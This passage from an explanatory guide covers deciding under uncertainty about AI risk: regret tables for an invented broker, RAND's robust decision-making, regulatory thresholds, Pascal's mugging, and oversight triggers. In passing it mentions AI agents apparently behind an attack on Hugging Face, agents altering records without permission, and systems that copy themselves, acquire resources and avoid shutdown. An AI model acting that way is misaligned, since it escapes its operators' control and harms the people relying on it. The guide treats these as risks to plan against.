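| Freeze adoption | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

The freeze costs more than restricted deployment in both futures, so the managers can reject it without discussing probabilities. Restricted deployment also has by far the lowest maximum regret.

Free deployment would still be the better choice if rapid progress were unlikely enough. Restricted deployment costs £0.7 million more than free deployment if progress is slow and £8 million less if it is rapid. If p is the probability of rapid progress, restricted deployment is cheaper on average when 8p is greater than 0.7(1 - p), or p is above about 8%. A manager who puts the probability at 20% expects restricted deployment to cost £1.8 million and free deployment £2.8 million. For a manager who puts it at 80%, the figures are £3.4 million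 and £9.7 million. Both should vote for restricted deployment, even though they disagree sharply about AI.

The two managers would have disagreed if the firm had considered only free deployment and a freeze. A freeze is cheaper than free deployment only when rapid progress is more than about 58% likely, so one manager would have chosen free deployment and the other a freeze. Adding a middle option allowed them to agree without any new evidence about AI.

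The managers don't need to estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone. If it did, all three options would end equally badly, and one broker's choice would hardly affect whether it happened, so the possibility doesn't change which option is best.

The firm would learn more from estimating the cost of its manual fallback properly than from another debate about AGI, because changes in the cost estimates could change the decision. The manager who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should switch to free deployment if the expense of keeping trained staff raised the cost of restricted deployment above £2.5 million under slow progress. The same manager should also switch if free deployment would cost less than £6.8 million under rapid progress, instead of £12 million.

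### Robust decision-making

The broker compared two futures by hand. Robust decision-making, a method that RAND Corporation researchers designed for deep uncertainty, uses a computer to compare hundreds or thousands. Deep uncertainty means that people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are. The researchers look for a plan that performs reasonably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

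Lempert and colleagues describe a cycle in which the people responsible for a decision first list their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then calculate how a plan would perform under many combinations of assumptions and search the results for the conditions in which it fails. The group considers changes that would fix those weaknesses and decides whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. If not, it starts again with a new plan.

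In 2005 a water agency in southern California planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, but had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. In about 120 of them, it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Most of those failures required three things together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of it reached the underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Another version kept the same early investments, but the agency would check every five years and take corrective action if the gap between supply and demand had grown too large. It failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose this version and added some early investment, which reduced the failures to 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported the plan.

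The second case is about terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew the scheme, and wanted to know whether it saved taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured property owners. Two government agencies had concluded that the scheme would cost taxpayers money because they assumed Congress would pay these owners nothing. Under almost any other assumption about Congress, the scheme saved taxpayers money.

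An organisation planning for AI might mistakenly spend months estimating the probability of a disaster, when the outcome for it depends more on whether its supplier would keep the service running during an investigation, or whether its insurer would pay.

These accounts come from the method's developers, who chose which cases to publicise. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes the same approach for AI, using thousands of computer-generated scenarios and no probability estimates.

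That would be harder for AI than for water. A water model rests on well-understood facts about rain and pipes, but no tested model connects a company's decisions to an AI takeover. Generating 10,000 scenarios from an untested model mostly repeats the modeller's assumptions. People also reintroduce probabilities, without stating them, when they count failures. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 cases has a 60% chance of failure only if the cases are equally likely, and the analysts chose the cases. The method works best for questions such as how the broker would cope if its main supplier withdrew a model for three months, because staff can estimate most of the costs.

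### Decisions that change the risk itself

In the broker's table, the chance of rapid progress is the same whichever option the firm chooses. But a leading AI developer's decision to train a larger model affects how fast AI progresses and how dangerous the results are. Funders and regulators can affect the risk too, so both the size of the risk and how much of it their decision would remove matter to them.

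Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator is considering a rule that would cost $500 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe, which it expects would cause $100 trillion in damage. The expected benefit is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by $10 trillion, so the rule is worthwhile only if that probability is above 5%. The regulator should adopt the rule if it accepts the worried group's 25%, and reject it if it accepts the sceptics' 0.1%. If it combines the two estimates, the decision depends on the method, because one method gives 12.6%, which is above the threshold, and the other gives 1.8%, which is below it.

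The assumption that the rule removes a tenth of the risk is at least as uncertain as the probability. If it removed only a hundredth, the threshold would rise to 50%. Some precautions might even increase the risk, for example if a careful company paused and a careless one took the lead. A regulator should therefore ask experts to estimate the risk both with and without the rule, because people who agree on the risk without it may disagree completely on the risk with it.

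Governments can still take measures that make sense on either view. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course AI takes, and keep its long-term options open, rather than aim to win the race or restrict progress. People with different forecasts can support this strategy, as they can the broker's middle option. But it leaves out limits on the pace of development, which Amodei and others want governments to coordinate. Whether those limits would do more good than harm does depend on how large the risk is.

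### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A well-known weakness of multiplying probabilities by losses is that a large enough loss can outweigh everything else, even if its probability is minute. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. Someone who also counts 10 million billion people who might live in the future gets 10 million expected deaths from the same chance, and would have to put this risk ahead of almost any present problem.

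In Nick Bostrom's story *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying, but the mugger can keep promising more until the reward multiplied by its tiny probability is worth more than the wallet.

Most people who worry about AI are not reasoning like Pascal in this story, though critics sometimes accuse them of it. Probabilities of 5% and 25% are not tiny, and even the sceptics' 0.1% would be an alarming risk of failure for a dam or an aircraft. The criticism does apply to anyone who accepts that the risk is one in a billion and still demands that AI safety come first because so much is at stake.

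Two proposed solutions have both drawn objections. The first is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million. But a disaster could happen in 10,000 separate ways, each with a probability just under the cut-off, for a total risk of about 1%. The second is to limit how bad any loss can count as being, which implies that deaths beyond the limit make no difference.

In practice, it helps to ask what evidence there is that a particular action would reduce the risk. For probabilities as small as one in a billion, there is rarely any, and it is usually just as plausible that the action would increase the risk. Banning a research tool might prevent an extinction, or it might block the discovery that would have prevented one. Without evidence that one outcome is more likely than the other, neither is a reason to act.

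Far-fetched futures can distort the regret table even more than they distort expected values, because worst regret ignores probability. Suppose someone at the brokerage adds a future in which a freeze somehow saves £1 billion. The worst regret of restricted deployment jumps from £0.7 million to £1 billion, and the freeze looks best, however unlikely that future is. The managers should include a future only if someone can explain how the firm's options would lead to different results in it, and they should check that the preferred option doesn't depend on the least likely future.

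### Triggers and a review date

An organisation planning under this much uncertainty needs a way to change its plan. It can set triggers, which are observable events, chosen in advance, that will lead it to make a change, such as the growing supply gap in the water agency's case.

AI developers also use triggers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. For AI that improves AI, one sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The American terrorism insurance scheme has a simpler trigger. Under the rules from 2020, the government shares insurers' losses only if they exceed $200 million in total.

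Most organisations should copy the insurance trigger, because it is based on an amount of money, which outsiders can check. A developer, by contrast, judges for itself whether its model has reached a level, and it can change the levels. Its announcements are useful to customers, but they also need triggers they can observe without the developer's help.

A trigger must also leave enough time to act. OpenAI needed a week after the Hugging Face attack to establish that its agents were probably responsible. A customer that waited for the supplier to confirm a problem before restricting its agents would have acted too late. If the broker needs two weeks to get enough staff ready for manual work, it should choose an earlier warning sign or keep more people ready.

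The broker might adopt the triggers below. The thresholds are invented, like the firm.

| Observation | Change of plan |
|---|---|
| An agent alters a record it had no permission to alter, at the firm or at another customer of the same supplier | Remove the agent's ability to change records that day and start manual work |
| In a surprise drill, staff take more than an hour to cut off every agent | Grant no new permissions until a drill succeeds |
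| The firm's insurer excludes losses caused by AI agents | Recalculate the cost table before renewing the policy |
| METR or a similar organisation finds that a system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Hold a board meeting within 30 days to reconsider which systems agents can reach |
| Agents pass the same test four quarters in a row, including after model updates | Loosen permissions for one type of work |

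The last trigger is as important as the others because, if every trigger tightened the restrictions, the plan would slowly turn into the freeze that the managers rejected.

A named person should watch for each trigger and have the authority to act on it without another meeting. Some changes are too gradual to set off a trigger, so the firm also needs a scheduled review, perhaps every six months. Between reviews, a new forecast alone should not reopen the decision, because forecasters change their predicted dates too often.

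### Common errors

Some organisations postpone the decision until there is "more clarity" among the experts, often requesting another panel. But the adversarial project hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides. Waiting is also a choice. If the broker's staff already use agents without restrictions, postponing the decision means free deployment, which is the option with the largest worst-case regret.

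A board paper that puts the risk at 3.7%, or ranks ten projects by multiplying guesses, is falsely precise. It should state whether a risk ten times higher or lower would change the ranking, because a rough estimate is enough if it wouldn't.

People also treat doubt as if it meant no risk. A typical example is a risk register that omits AI agents because "the experts disagree" or the danger is "unproven". An entry for AI agents would also cover fraud, failed suppliers and cyberattacks, which many sceptics about extinction expect too.

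Alarm can also take the place of a plan. A chief executive might sign an open letter about extinction when nobody at the company can list which systems its AI agents can change. Or the company might ban AI the week after a frightening news story, and staff keep using it through personal accounts that the security team can't see. In both cases, it helps to ask who will do what differently next week, with what budget, and how anyone will know whether it worked.
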